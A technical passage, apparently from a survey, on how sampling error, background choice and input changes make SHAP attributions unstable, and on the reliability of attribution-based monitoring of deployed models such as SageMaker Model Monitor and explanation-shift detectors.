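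Comparing only the leading feature doesn't require a baseline. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs named different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons, and for 67.7% of borrowers the five runs did not all name the same one. Swaps between third and fourth place cannot explain these disagreements. RBO also exceeded its baseline in 23% to 42% of comparisons on this dataset for three of the five model types.

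On every dataset except German Credit, KernelSHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate every coalition, so the disagreement must come from the choice of background rows. Raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of differing top-three sets from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit, and using the whole training set cut it to about zero on Diabetes. On German Credit, KernelSHAP evaluated 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions, and the seed did not control all the randomness in choosing them. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the background rows from that of coalition sampling on this dataset, where 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks still differed with the full background.

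Explanations were generally less stable for predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 than for confident predictions, those above 0.9 or below 0.1. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because the features' SHAP values for those predictions are small and close together. If the average predicted risk matches the 6.7% default rate, the ten SHAP values for a borrower with a predicted risk of 3% sum to only −0.037.

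For one German Credit applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94, no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. The feature for existing credits had a share of 0.004 in one run and 0.084 in another, and ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were each in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

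Explanations computed with K-means backgrounds barely changed from run to run, but they differed from explanations that used the full training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random rows. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, because some neural networks' outputs did not match between the sampled and full-background runs. K-means changes the value function, so its explanations can agree closely with one another while estimating a different target.

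The study includes no text, event histories or other long sequences. The closest case is a side experiment on heart-rhythm records with 278 features, in which KernelSHAP kept only ten non-zero shares per explanation. Two runs had only about five of those ten features in common, and their top-three sets differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons. This is consistent with the low top-five agreement that Yang and colleagues found on text with few samples. The experiment changed the dataset, sampling and feature selection as well as the number of features, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

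### Whether near-ties matter

An engineer who looked at the shares in the first two runs of the six-event example would conclude from both that A dominates and the other five events contribute about 0.05 each. For that engineer's purposes, the rank correlation of −0.14 overstates how much the two explanations differ.

Many people compare the rankings instead. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 84% called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation and 72% also looked carefully at its order. Nearly all said that attribution sizes from different methods are not comparable, so they judged disagreement by rank. Two runs of the same SHAP method don't have this problem, because their shares are in the same units. For such runs, it is useful to check the top features, as the interviews suggest, and also to measure how much the shares differ.

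The people who could lose the most from a change in feature ranking may never see the SHAP values. If a bank gives a rejected applicant three reasons and the third and fourth features are nearly tied, sampling error determines which of the two the applicant hears about. Either would describe the model about equally well, but the applicant may spend a year fixing the one on the list and never learn of the other.

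More computation can determine which of two features ranks higher when their importance differs slightly, but not when they are exactly tied, so it is often better to report the tie. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) gives each feature a range of possible ranks and allows features with nearly equal importance to share a rank. The method covers average importance over many predictions, where the order of features can also change between samples. With samples of 50 observations from a bike-rental dataset, two features appeared in one order 69% of the time and in the reverse order 29% of the time. For single predictions, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests of whether the samples support the reported set of top features or their order.

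Hwang and colleagues did not measure the gaps within individual explanations, so we can't tell how many of the changes on Give Me Some Credit involved near-ties. With random backgrounds, the average Euclidean distance from the full-background explanation was 0.006 to 0.010, or 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points of risk. This is small but not negligible, since the average risk is 6.7%.

One way to separate the two situations is to count a reversal only if two players swap order between runs and the gap between them exceeds a chosen margin in both. With a margin of 0.01, the first two runs of the six-event example contain no reversals, but the German Credit applicant's explanations contain one between savings status and existing credits. The share of savings status stayed between 0.028 and 0.065 in all five runs, so the share of existing credits was at least 0.024 lower in one run and at least 0.019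 higher in another.

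## How estimation error can look like a change in behaviour

Suppose an engineer explains the same complaint letter before and after a model update and finds that one phrase's share has fallen from 0.04 to zero. It is tempting to conclude that the model no longer relies on the phrase. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The attributions differ by more than estimation error, so the target values differ.
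2. Both explanations use the same reference input and the same players.
3. Both explanations are of the same input.
4. The two models' outputs differ on inputs that occur in use, and not only on masked ones.

If the first three premises hold, the two models must give different outputs for at least one coalition, but that coalition may be a text nobody would write. The fourth premise rules out that case.

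A changed attribution has five possible causes, and four of them make a premise false.

| Cause | Example | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A rerun draws different orderings | The target values differ |
| Changed reference or grouping | The new background data contain older clients | Both explanations use the same reference and players |
| Changed input | This month's applicants are older than last month's | Both explanations are of the same input |
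| Model difference confined to masked inputs | Retraining changes the score of a row of padding tokens | The outputs differ on inputs that occur in use |
| Behaviour change | Retraining changes the scores of real letters | None |

Several causes can act at once, because routine retraining may change the background data and the random orderings as well as the weights. A deterministic explainer such as DeepSHAP does not guarantee the first premise either, because its bias can differ between two models.

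*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks a model during training by explaining the same set of texts after each epoch (one pass through the training data). It defines drift as one minus the Spearman correlation between successive token attributions, and interprets high drift as a sign that the model is still reallocating importance across tokens. Using the same texts rules out a changed input, but this interpretation also requires an explainer with little noise. Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 between KernelSHAP runs with 2,000 samples on Yelp reviews, which would count as a drift of 0.63 with no training between runs.

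### A text with 500 equivalent tokens

In an extreme case, sampling error alone can produce a convincing but misleading explanation. A filter outputs 1 if a document contains any of 500 equivalent tokens and 0 otherwise. The document to be explained consists of exactly those 500 tokens, and the reference input contains none of them.

In any ordering, the first token added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other 499 add nothing. Each token comes first in one in 500 orderings, so every token's exact Shapley value is 0.002.

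Estimating the shares with 25 orderings takes 12,525 model calls. Each ordering gives all its credit to one token, which adds 1/25, or 0.04, to that token's share after averaging. At most 25 tokens can therefore get a nonzero share. Usually each of them gets 0.04, twenty times its exact share, while the remaining 475 or so get zero. A token that comes first in two orderings gets 0.08.

If the explanation is run twice, only 1.2 tokens on average receive a share both times, and in 29% of cases none do. An engineer who explained the document once before an update and once after it would see about 23 tokens drop to zero and about 23 others rise from zero to 0.04. The model would seem to rely on different words, even if the update had changed nothing.

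The engineer would see little in the SHAP output to suggest an estimation error. The shares add up to 1 in both runs, as they should, and the estimator is unbiased. Deleting all the tokens that received a share reveals the error, because the filter still outputs 1.

The variance formula for permutation sampling predicts this problem. A token's marginal contribution is 1 with probability 0.002 and otherwise 0, so its standard deviation is 0.045. After 25 orderings, the standard error is 0.009, more than four times the token's share of 0.002. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take 499 orderings, or about 250,000 model calls.

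Adding up the shares over larger units helps, but not enough. If the document has ten pages of 50 tokens, each page has an exact share of 0.1, estimated with a standard error of 0.06. Between two runs, the estimated shares of about two of the ten pages would change by 0.12 or more, and someone could easily describe this as the model now relying on page seven instead of page three.

Few real documents are this redundant, but milder redundancy is common in long texts. A reviewer who loved a meal may say so in a dozen ways, and the instruction that Wang and colleagues inserted five times in each document may have behaved like a five-token version of this filter.

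### Errors that must cancel

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both force the shares to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The exact shares have the same sum, so the errors must add up to zero:

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)=0.$$

When a run on the 500-token document credits 25 different tokens, their attributions are each 0.038 too high, for a total error of 0.95. The other 475 attributions are each 0.002 too low, which also adds up to 0.95.

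For KernelSHAP, the algebra in Covert and Lee shows where the correction goes. In their unbiased version, the regression first produces unconstrained estimates $u_i$, whose sum is generally wrong, and then removes an equal part of the surplus from each of the $L$ players:

$$\hat\phi_i=u_i-\frac1L\Bigl(\sum_j u_j-\bigl[v(N)-v(\emptyset)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Suppose there are ten players and noise raises one player's unconstrained estimate by 0.10. That player's reported share rises by 0.09, and each of the other nine falls by 0.01. The overestimate for one player therefore makes the model appear to rely slightly less on all the others. In the ordinary version of KernelSHAP, how the correction is divided depends on which coalitions the software sampled.

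With only two players, the errors are equal and opposite. If one run on "not good" uses the order that starts with "good" and the next run uses the other order, the share of "good" falls by 0.7 and that of "not" rises by 0.7. Because the two shares have a fixed sum, the rise follows from the fall and does not confirm it, though an analyst might think it does.

In a long text, an error in one token's share is usually offset by small errors in many others. If all $L$ errors have the same variance and every pair is equally correlated, the correlation is $-1/(L-1)$, which is only −0.002 for 500 tokens. But when someone sums the shares into two groups, such as account history and recent transactions, the errors in the two totals are equal and opposite. The two halves of a report that a fraud model "relies less on history and more on recent activity" are therefore the same observation.

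If the model's outputs for the full input and the reference input stay the same, real changes in the exact SHAP values must also add up to zero, so cancellation is not a sign of noise.

### False alarms among 500 tokens

Suppose an analyst compares two explanations of a 500-token text and flags every token whose share has moved by more than three standard errors. If nothing has changed and the errors are normally distributed, each token has a 0.27% chance of being flagged, so the analyst should expect an average of $500\times0.0027=1.35$ false flags per comparison. This average holds even if the errors are correlated. If they are nearly independent, about 74% of comparisons will contain at least one false flag.

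The relevant standard error is that of the difference between two runs, which is $s\sqrt2$ if each run has a standard error of $s$. An analyst who mistakenly sets the threshold at $3s$ is using only 2.12 standard errors of the difference, which raises the expected number of false flags to about 17.

If the analyst compares the averages of five runs per model and estimates the standard error from those same ten runs, that estimate is itself noisy, which makes extreme ratios of the difference to its standard error more common.

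| How the analyst sets the threshold | Chance of a false flag per token | Expected false flags per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Three known standard errors of the difference | 0.27% | 1.35 |
| Three standard errors of the difference, estimated from five runs per model | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Three standard errors of a single run | 3.4% | 17 |
| Three known standard errors of the difference, for the 500-token filter with 25 orderings | 9.3% | 46 |

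The value in the last row is high because the filter's errors are far from normal. The standard error of the difference is 0.0126, so the threshold is 0.038. A single extra credit of 0.04 exceeds it, so every token that comes first more often in one run than in the other gets a flag. Using the correct standard error therefore gives little protection against false flags when a few rare events determine a share.

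Looking only at the token that moved most has the same problem. With 500 independent normal errors, the largest movement exceeds 3.2 standard errors in half of all comparisons. Raising the threshold to about 3.9 would keep the chance of any false flag in a text to about 5%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, and Goldwasser and Hooker use it to judge their tests of SHAP rankings, with 50 repeated runs on each input. The rate applies to each text separately, so an analyst who checks 1,000 texts at this threshold would still expect about 50 false flags.

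Measuring the noise properly can take a long time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, computing one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one GPU, although each borrower had only ten features. Five runs would take about five days, which gives teams a reason to compare single runs without measuring the noise.

### Differences that appear only on masked inputs

More sampling removes these false alarms, but exact shares can also mislead. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The original and fine-tuned models made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, yet under independent filling the average share of sex fell to zero. Under conditional filling, the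 two models' explanations were similar.

The other columns carry much of the same information, as when a price is listed in two currencies. If they determine a person's sex exactly, a developer can replace the sex column in the model's formula with a calculation from those columns. The new formula's outputs differ from the original's only on records that combine one person's sex with another person's other details.

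Frye and colleagues conclude that such models have the same gender bias, because their predictions for real people are alike. But the fall in the share still helps an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the sex column. If a new form left that column blank, the original model's predictions might change while the new model's would not. To find out whether women now get different predictions, the auditor has to compare the predictions.

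Someone can also exploit the gap deliberately. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on models that, for realistic inputs, rely solely on a sensitive feature such as race. Changing the models' responses to unrealistic inputs was enough to reduce that feature's share of the attribution to zero. An auditor who saw the share disappear after an update could wrongly conclude that the developer had removed the bias.

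Masking inputs can itself create records that an anomaly detector classifies as unusual. Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that detects unusual records, identified every outlier correctly. Yet under independent filling, the five largest shares of the attribution did not all go to the five abnormal features in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level.

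Splicing two records together caused the errors. If the software fills gaps in a record centred on 0 with values from a record centred on 1, the result mixes the two and looks like an outlier. The detector was right to flag this mixed record, but its response did little to explain why the original record was unusual.

Language models have a related weakness. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study how masking parts of an input systematically pushes predictions towards one class, even when the masked parts are irrelevant. Their tests include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, with a placeholder string replacing the masked words. They measure the skew by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete inputs.

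Training a simple linear correction of the model's outputs reduced the skew without changing the model. On brain scans, SHAP's rankings of important regions also improved by the paper's measure. The skew therefore affects attributions, so an update that changes the skew can change the attributions too.

### Changes in the input

Monitoring often compares this month's attributions with last month's, but the inputs are rarely the same. The fraud model, for example, adds 0.01 to its score for each year of a client's age, and the average age in the background data is 45. If the average client is 50 in one month and 60 in the next, the average attribution to age triples from 0.05 to 0.15. The new attributions are correct, and neither the model nor the background has changed.

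Similar inputs can have very different SHAP values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which people of the same or nearly the same age have SHAP values with opposite signs. It also notes that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is. An input's SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a fixed average, so if the output jumps between two similar inputs, at least one SHAP value must jump too.

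A model's output can stay steady while its exact SHAP values change. An electricity forecast might be 4 units above average at six o'clock, with 3 units due to the cold and 1 to the hour. An hour later, it could still be 4 units above average, but with 1 unit due to the cold and 3 to the hour. In this case, the change in SHAP values correctly reflects a change in the situation.

*Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) shows how to tell noise from changing data, using iTransformer, a transformer for time series. The study ranked input channels by permutation importance, which measures how much the forecast error changes when values from elsewhere replace a channel's own. Permutation importance is not a SHAP method, but the same way of telling noise from changing data would work for SHAP.

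On ETTh1, a dataset of readings from an electricity transformer, the rankings from two random halves of the test data had a median correlation of 0.94 when judged by the error at the end of the forecast. Rankings from different consecutive periods had a correlation of only 0.36. Random noise in the estimate would have affected the random halves too, so most of the disagreement between periods probably came from differences in the data. Some of it may still be noise, since each period contained only a quarter of the data.

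On a solar-power dataset, by contrast, even the importance scores from random halves had a correlation of just 0.06, so a different ranking next month would not be evidence of a change in behaviour. Measuring importance by the error over the whole forecast raised the correlation to 0.83, so most of the instability came from the choice of what to explain.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) say in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that DeepSHAP's attributions for EEG recordings of brain activity oscillate rapidly from one time window to the next, even when the model's output is stable. They blame the explanation method for the oscillation.

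The Explanation Reliability Index converts an average distance between explanations, called drift ($\Delta$), into a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change. Separate versions measure the effect of input noise, duplicated features, further training and the passage of time. The version for time averages the distance between attributions for successive time steps.

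Their own results do not support the claim about EEG. The table gives the reported temporal drift for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a baseline of random attributions.

| Data | Model | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Two-layer feedforward network | 0.0236 | 0.0121 | 0.0042 |
| Human activity from motion sensors | Two-layer feedforward network | 0.0034 | 0.0114 | 0.0021 |
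| Norwegian electricity demand | Two-layer LSTM | 0.9486 | 0.8752 | 0.0061 |

On the EEG data, SHAP had about half the drift of Integrated Gradients, the method that Sengupta and colleagues praise for its smoothness. The EEG model was not a sequence model, but SHAP also had less drift than Integrated Gradients on the only sequence model in the table, an LSTM (a recurrent network) for electricity demand.

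The values in the table's drift column may not be drift. Random attributions should change more over time than any other kind, yet they have the lowest values on all three datasets. That would make sense if the column held cosine similarities, which are close to zero for unrelated vectors. The text is inconsistent about what the values mean. For Integrated Gradients on EEG, it gives a reliability score of 0.977, which is what the formula yields for a drift of 0.0236. For electricity demand, it gives a score of about 0.95, which is the drift value from the table, while the formula would yield 0.51. The results also include a SHAP drift of −0.2885 between training checkpoints, which is impossible because an average distance cannot be negative.

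If the values are similarities, neither method was much smoother than random attributions on EEG, and SHAP was somewhat less smooth than Integrated Gradients on electricity demand. The second result would be modest evidence about one small LSTM, and it would not show that the explanations changed while the forecasts stayed the same.

To rule out a change in the model, Sengupta and colleagues say their scores for input noise and further training confirm that its predictions are stable. But those scores measure how much the explanations change, so they cannot show whether the predictions changed. If the background stays the same, DeepSHAP has no sampling error from one window to the next. Any oscillation would then come from the changing input, through either the exact shares or DeepSHAP's bias. Telling these apart requires the exact shares or a close estimate of them.

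A high score on the index is not evidence of a correct explanation either, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. An explainer that always returns the same numbers gets a perfect score.

### Real changes that look like noise

An engineer who has seen many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Suppose an update to the 500-token filter accidentally cuts off every document after 250 tokens. The output for the example document is still 1, but the filter now misses any document whose only listed token comes after the cutoff.

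The exact shares become 0.004 for each token in the first half and zero for each token in the second. With 25 orderings, a comparison of individual tokens looks just like a harmless rerun, with about 23 tokens losing their share and about 23 others gaining one. Summing the shares over each half reveals the fault. The second half's share was 0.5 before the update, with a standard error of 0.1, and is now exactly zero. Under the old model, the chance of getting zero from 25 orderings is about one in 33 million.

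Strict thresholds also miss real changes. If a token's exact share changes by three standard errors of the difference, the three-standard-error rule detects the change half the time. The 3.9 threshold, which keeps false flags rare across 500 tokens, detects it only about one time in five. When a comparison flags no tokens, the estimates may just have been too noisy to reveal a change.

Sampling error is not always the main source of variation, either. In a test with 30 features, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) counted the pairs of features whose order was unstable. KernelSHAP's noise made 11% of pairs unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. Estimation noise would therefore usually have been the wrong explanation for a changed ranking in that test, although the networks might still have agreed on realistic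 inputs.

Stable explanations can also be falsely reassuring. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, applied a fixed isolation forest to four successive periods of card transactions and explained its scores with ExIFFI, a method that reads feature importance from the forest's splits. The top five features' share of importance barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.17, while the model's F1 score, which combines the fraction of frauds caught with the fraction of alerts that were correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Stable explanations were unsurprising because the model had not changed, but they did not show that it was catching fraud less well.

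Ozechi also retrained the forest on each period and tested whether the old explanations still applied. For each explanation, Ozechi set the five highest-ranked features to typical values and measured how much the new model's score changed. The old explanations still identified features that mattered, but they were consistently less accurate than new ones.

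## Monitoring deployed models by their attributions

An attribution monitor raises an alert when a deployed model's attributions move away from a baseline. Its main advantage is that it needs no labels. Checking predictions against outcomes is more direct, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid. SHAP values need only the model, its inputs and some background data, so the bank can compute them the same day.

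Attributions can also change when the distribution of predictions does not. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the example of a model that adds two inputs. In the training data, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution, but with the training data as background, the first input's average attribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. With exact SHAP values and a fixed background, any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of attributions, because the attributions for each prediction add up to that prediction minus a constant.

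Checking the inputs directly would also reveal the swapped ranges, but it would raise alerts about inputs that the model ignores. Under independent filling, these inputs always have an attribution share of zero.

No label-free monitor can detect every failure. If a recession makes the same kinds of applicants default more often, the inputs, predictions and SHAP values all stay the same while the model becomes less accurate. Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), extends the work on explanation shift and accepts that attributions cannot reveal this kind of change without labels.

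### A drifting feature in a hospital model

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration with hospital records. They trained boosted decision trees on one year of data to predict how long a procedure would take, then simulated a deployment on the next three years. They used SHAP to divide the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. A feature's share was negative if it reduced the error and positive if it increased it.

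The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first reduced the model's error, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased it. Lundberg and colleagues found that new technology and staffing had changed how long ablation procedures for the condition took, and traced the feature's decline to this change.

They also deliberately introduced a fault by swapping the labels of two operating rooms two thirds of the way through the data. The fault was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share for one room's feature changed abruptly. In a third case, a spike in the share for general anaesthesia revealed an unnoticed, temporary configuration problem in the hospital's record system.

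This is good evidence that attributions can locate a fault, but not that they can do so without labels, because computing the error requires the actual duration of each procedure. SHAP has a fast exact method for decision trees, so the shares were exact and sampling error could not have produced any of the three signals.

### Amazon SageMaker's ranking score

SageMaker is Amazon's platform for building and running machine-learning models. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe its monitoring service, which handles attributions as follows:

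1. The service stores the inputs that a deployed model receives and the outputs it returns.
2. A companion tool, Clarify, computes SHAP values by querying the model.
3. The service combines the values into one global score per feature and ranks the features.
4. It compares this ranking with the ranking from the training data.
5. If the agreement score falls below 0.9, it raises an alert.

The agreement score is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. Let $a(f)$ be the global score of feature $f$ in the training data, $f_1,\dots,f_m$ the features in their training order and $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ the same features in their live order. Then

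$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The NDCG is 1 if the two orders match. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives a college-admissions example in which the attribution scores in the training data are 0.70 for the SAT, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data the order is reversed. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715 and the denominator is 1.040, so the NDCG is 0.69 and the service raises an alert. If only the SAT and grades had swapped places, the NDCG would have been 0.93 and the service would not have raised an alert, even though the most important feature had changed.

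Near-ties have much less effect, and swaps between near-tied neighbours do not trigger alerts on their own. In the six-event example, sampling error reversed the order of five nearly tied events, which gave a rank correlation of −0.14. If the first run's shares are the training scores, the same reversal gives an NDCG of 0.4146/0.4159 = 0.997, far above the alert threshold. With only two features, a swap triggers an alert only if the second feature's training score is less than about 62% of the first's, and with more features the gap must be wider.

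The drawback of this tolerance is that NDCG does not reflect the size of the live scores. Between the first and third runs of the six-event example, the leading share fell by two thirds but the order stayed the same, so the NDCG is exactly 1. NDCG also does not detect the swapped ranges in Mougan and colleagues' example. If the global score is the average absolute share, the two inputs tie in the training data, so the NDCG is 1 whatever their live order.

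Nigenda and colleagues report how often the service's alarms were correct for a measure of bias, but not for attributions. With about 2,000 records, the bias alarms were almost always correct.

Ranking features also assumes that each feature means the same thing in every input, which is true of a column in a table but not of the seventh token in a text. For text models, Nigenda and colleagues instead describe a monitor that compares the embeddings of incoming texts (the vectors that represent them inside the network) with those of the training texts.

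Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists attribution drift among the functions its suggested replacements support, but gives instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias. Google's Vertex AI also offers attribution monitoring, according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024).

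### Explanation shift

Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of SHAP values instead of rankings. They call a difference between the old and new distributions explanation shift, and they detect it in three steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out data from the training period and for the new data.
2. Train a classifier to tell whether a set of SHAP values comes from the old data or the new.
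3. Test the classifier on examples it has not seen and compute its AUC, the probability that it scores a random new example above a random old one.

An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the two apart. If the classifier is linear, its coefficients show which features' SHAP values changed most.

In one test, the model predicted the product of two independent inputs. In the new data, the inputs had a correlation of 0.2, but each input's own distribution was unchanged. With 50,000 examples in each dataset, a standard statistical test found no significant change in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60) but a significant change in both sets of SHAP values (p-values below $10^{-147}$). Under independent filling, each input's SHAP value is half the product, so it shifts when the correlation raises the average product from 0 to 0.2. The average prediction rises by the same amount,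 so a check of the predictions should also have found the change.

Mougan Navarro compared the method with several alternatives. In a simulation, the correlation between two inputs increased gradually. In a test on census data, the new data contained a growing proportion of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's score and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect.

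| What the monitor compares | Simulation | Census data, logistic regression | Census data, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SHAP rankings, with NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Predictions, with Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Comparing SHAP values worked well in all three tests. It did much better than NDCG but only slightly better than comparing predictions. The correlations from these tests do not measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm.

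In another test, models were trained on California data from 2014 and applied to 2018 data from each US state. California's 2018 data differed least from the baseline and Puerto Rico's most, mainly because of the attributions for place of birth. Knowing which feature contributed most to a difference helps an engineer decide where to look.

A detected shift does not predict a loss of performance. Mougan and colleagues say that their method does not overcome theorems showing that unlabelled data are not, in general, enough to predict such a loss. In their two-input example, if the true outcome is still the sum of the inputs, the model remains accurate after the inputs' ranges swap, even though the attributions have changed completely.

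### Whether attributions change before a model fails

Decker and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was unclear when attribution monitoring could reliably signal a fall in performance, and that attributions computed on shifted data might be unreliable. Two studies from 2026 give more specific answers.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found cases where attributions were of little use as a warning. They added noise to test data for random forests and boosted trees and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, the ten most important features stayed in the same order under one kind of noise. When they shifted age and race in the same data, the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features by SHAP before or after the shift.

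An auditor who relied on stable SHAP rankings would have missed the harm, because a ranking of features contains no information about who was wrongly flagged. This is not an error in the SHAP values, since measuring who was wrongly flagged requires labels.

The proposed framework adds other signals, including a small decision tree fitted to imitate the model. It raised an alert in all 22 tests, including one in which noise left the model's AUC unchanged at 75.7%. Every test used shifted data, so the results do not show how often the framework raises an alert when nothing has changed, and the paper acknowledges the risk of false alarms. Refitting a decision tree to a new sample can change its ranking of features even without a shift, so some alerts may have come from the explainer.

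Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured warning times directly. They studied the same question in neural networks that classify graphs, such as networks of transactions, using a learned explainer instead of SHAP to score each connection. They counted a model as failed once its prediction sets, designed to contain the correct label 90% of the time, no longer did so.

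In four kinds of gradual change, their monitor raised an alarm a median of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the failure. One of the four results depended on a second signal that they added after the original monitor had failed. The monitor gave no advance warning for a sudden change, as they had predicted.

Szandala and Raczkowski explain the early warnings by redundancy. The same mechanism would apply to SHAP values. Suppose a filter flags a message if it contains phrase A or phrase B, and most spam contains both. In those messages, each phrase has a 0.5 share of the attribution. If spammers stop using A, B's share rises to 1 while the filter still works. The filter fails only when they drop B as well, so the shares change before it fails. Szandala and Raczkowski found this pattern in their models. When connections of one type disappeared, models that could rely on a second type gave a median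 warning of 29 steps, while the others gave none. With sampled SHAP values, though, redundancy also makes the shares noisy, as it did for the 500-token filter.

On real Bitcoin transactions with an artificial gradual change, the main signal gave a median of 27 steps' warning. It produced no false alarms in 15 runs on unchanging data, while a second attribution signal produced false alarms in three. No signal warned of the abrupt shutdown of a darknet market, a real event in the data. The main signal also missed every failure in a simulation where the background density of the graphs changed, because the model's reliance on the important connections stayed the same.

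Szandala and Raczkowski also found an explanation artefact. Randomly renumbering a graph's nodes does not change the graph, but it moved a simple drift score by 0.69 in the simulation and 0.83 on the Bitcoin data. They removed the effect by grouping connections by structural role. A monitor that compares the seventh token's average share of the attribution from month to month has the same problem, because a greeting added to the start of every message would move every later word to a new position.

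### False alarms caused by the explainer

Monitors make many comparisons, so even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. An hourly monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 88 a year. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) measured false alarms for five common ways of comparing new data with reference data. The population stability index raised many false alarms on small batches but improved substantially above about 200 examples. Correcting for the number of comparisons reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes. The study is about drift detectors in general, so its measurements don't include the error that the explainer adds in an attribution monitor.

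No study appears to have measured how often an attribution monitor raises a false alarm because of the explainer. Most of the work above could not have measured this, because it used exact SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues explained only tree models, using SHAP's exact tree method, as did Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan. Mougan and colleagues used the same method for their tree models. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan rejected LIME, which perturbs the input at random, because they could not have distinguished its random variation from drift. The same objection applies to KernelSHAP and permutation sampling.

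Neural sequence models have no equivalent of the exact tree method, so any of these monitors would need an estimator such as KernelSHAP, which has sampling error, or DeepSHAP, which is biased. SageMaker's monitor already has sampling error because it computes SHAP values by querying the model.

Simple calculations show that the explainer alone could cause an alert. If a monitor of the linear fraud model draws 100 new background rows for each batch, the age shares of all clients in a batch move together, typically by 0.021 from the previous batch. A classifier that compares the two batches would have an AUC of about 0.54. With 10,000 clients in each test set, that is about ten standard errors above 0.5, so the monitor would report a clear shift even if the model and the clients were the same. Using the same background rows for every batch prevents this.

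Averaging over many inputs does not always remove sampling error. If the global score is the average absolute attribution, positive and negative errors both add to it instead of cancelling. A feature whose exact attribution is zero on every input then gets a score of about 0.8 times the standard error of its estimate for a single input, however many inputs the monitor averages.

Suppose feature P always adds 0.02 to the output, while Q and R each add 0.2 alone but nothing together. The exact shares of Q and R are then zero. With 400 orderings per input, the estimates of these two shares have a standard error of 0.01, so the global scores are 0.020 for P and 0.008 for Q and R. If the hourly job uses only 25 orderings to save money, the standard error rises to 0.04 and Q and R each score 0.032. P drops from first place to last, the NDCG falls to 0.79 and the monitor raises an alert. With three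 features the shares could be computed exactly, but the same can happen with many more. Using the same number of orderings for the baseline and the live data prevents this alert. Fixing the number of model calls is not enough, because longer inputs then get fewer orderings.

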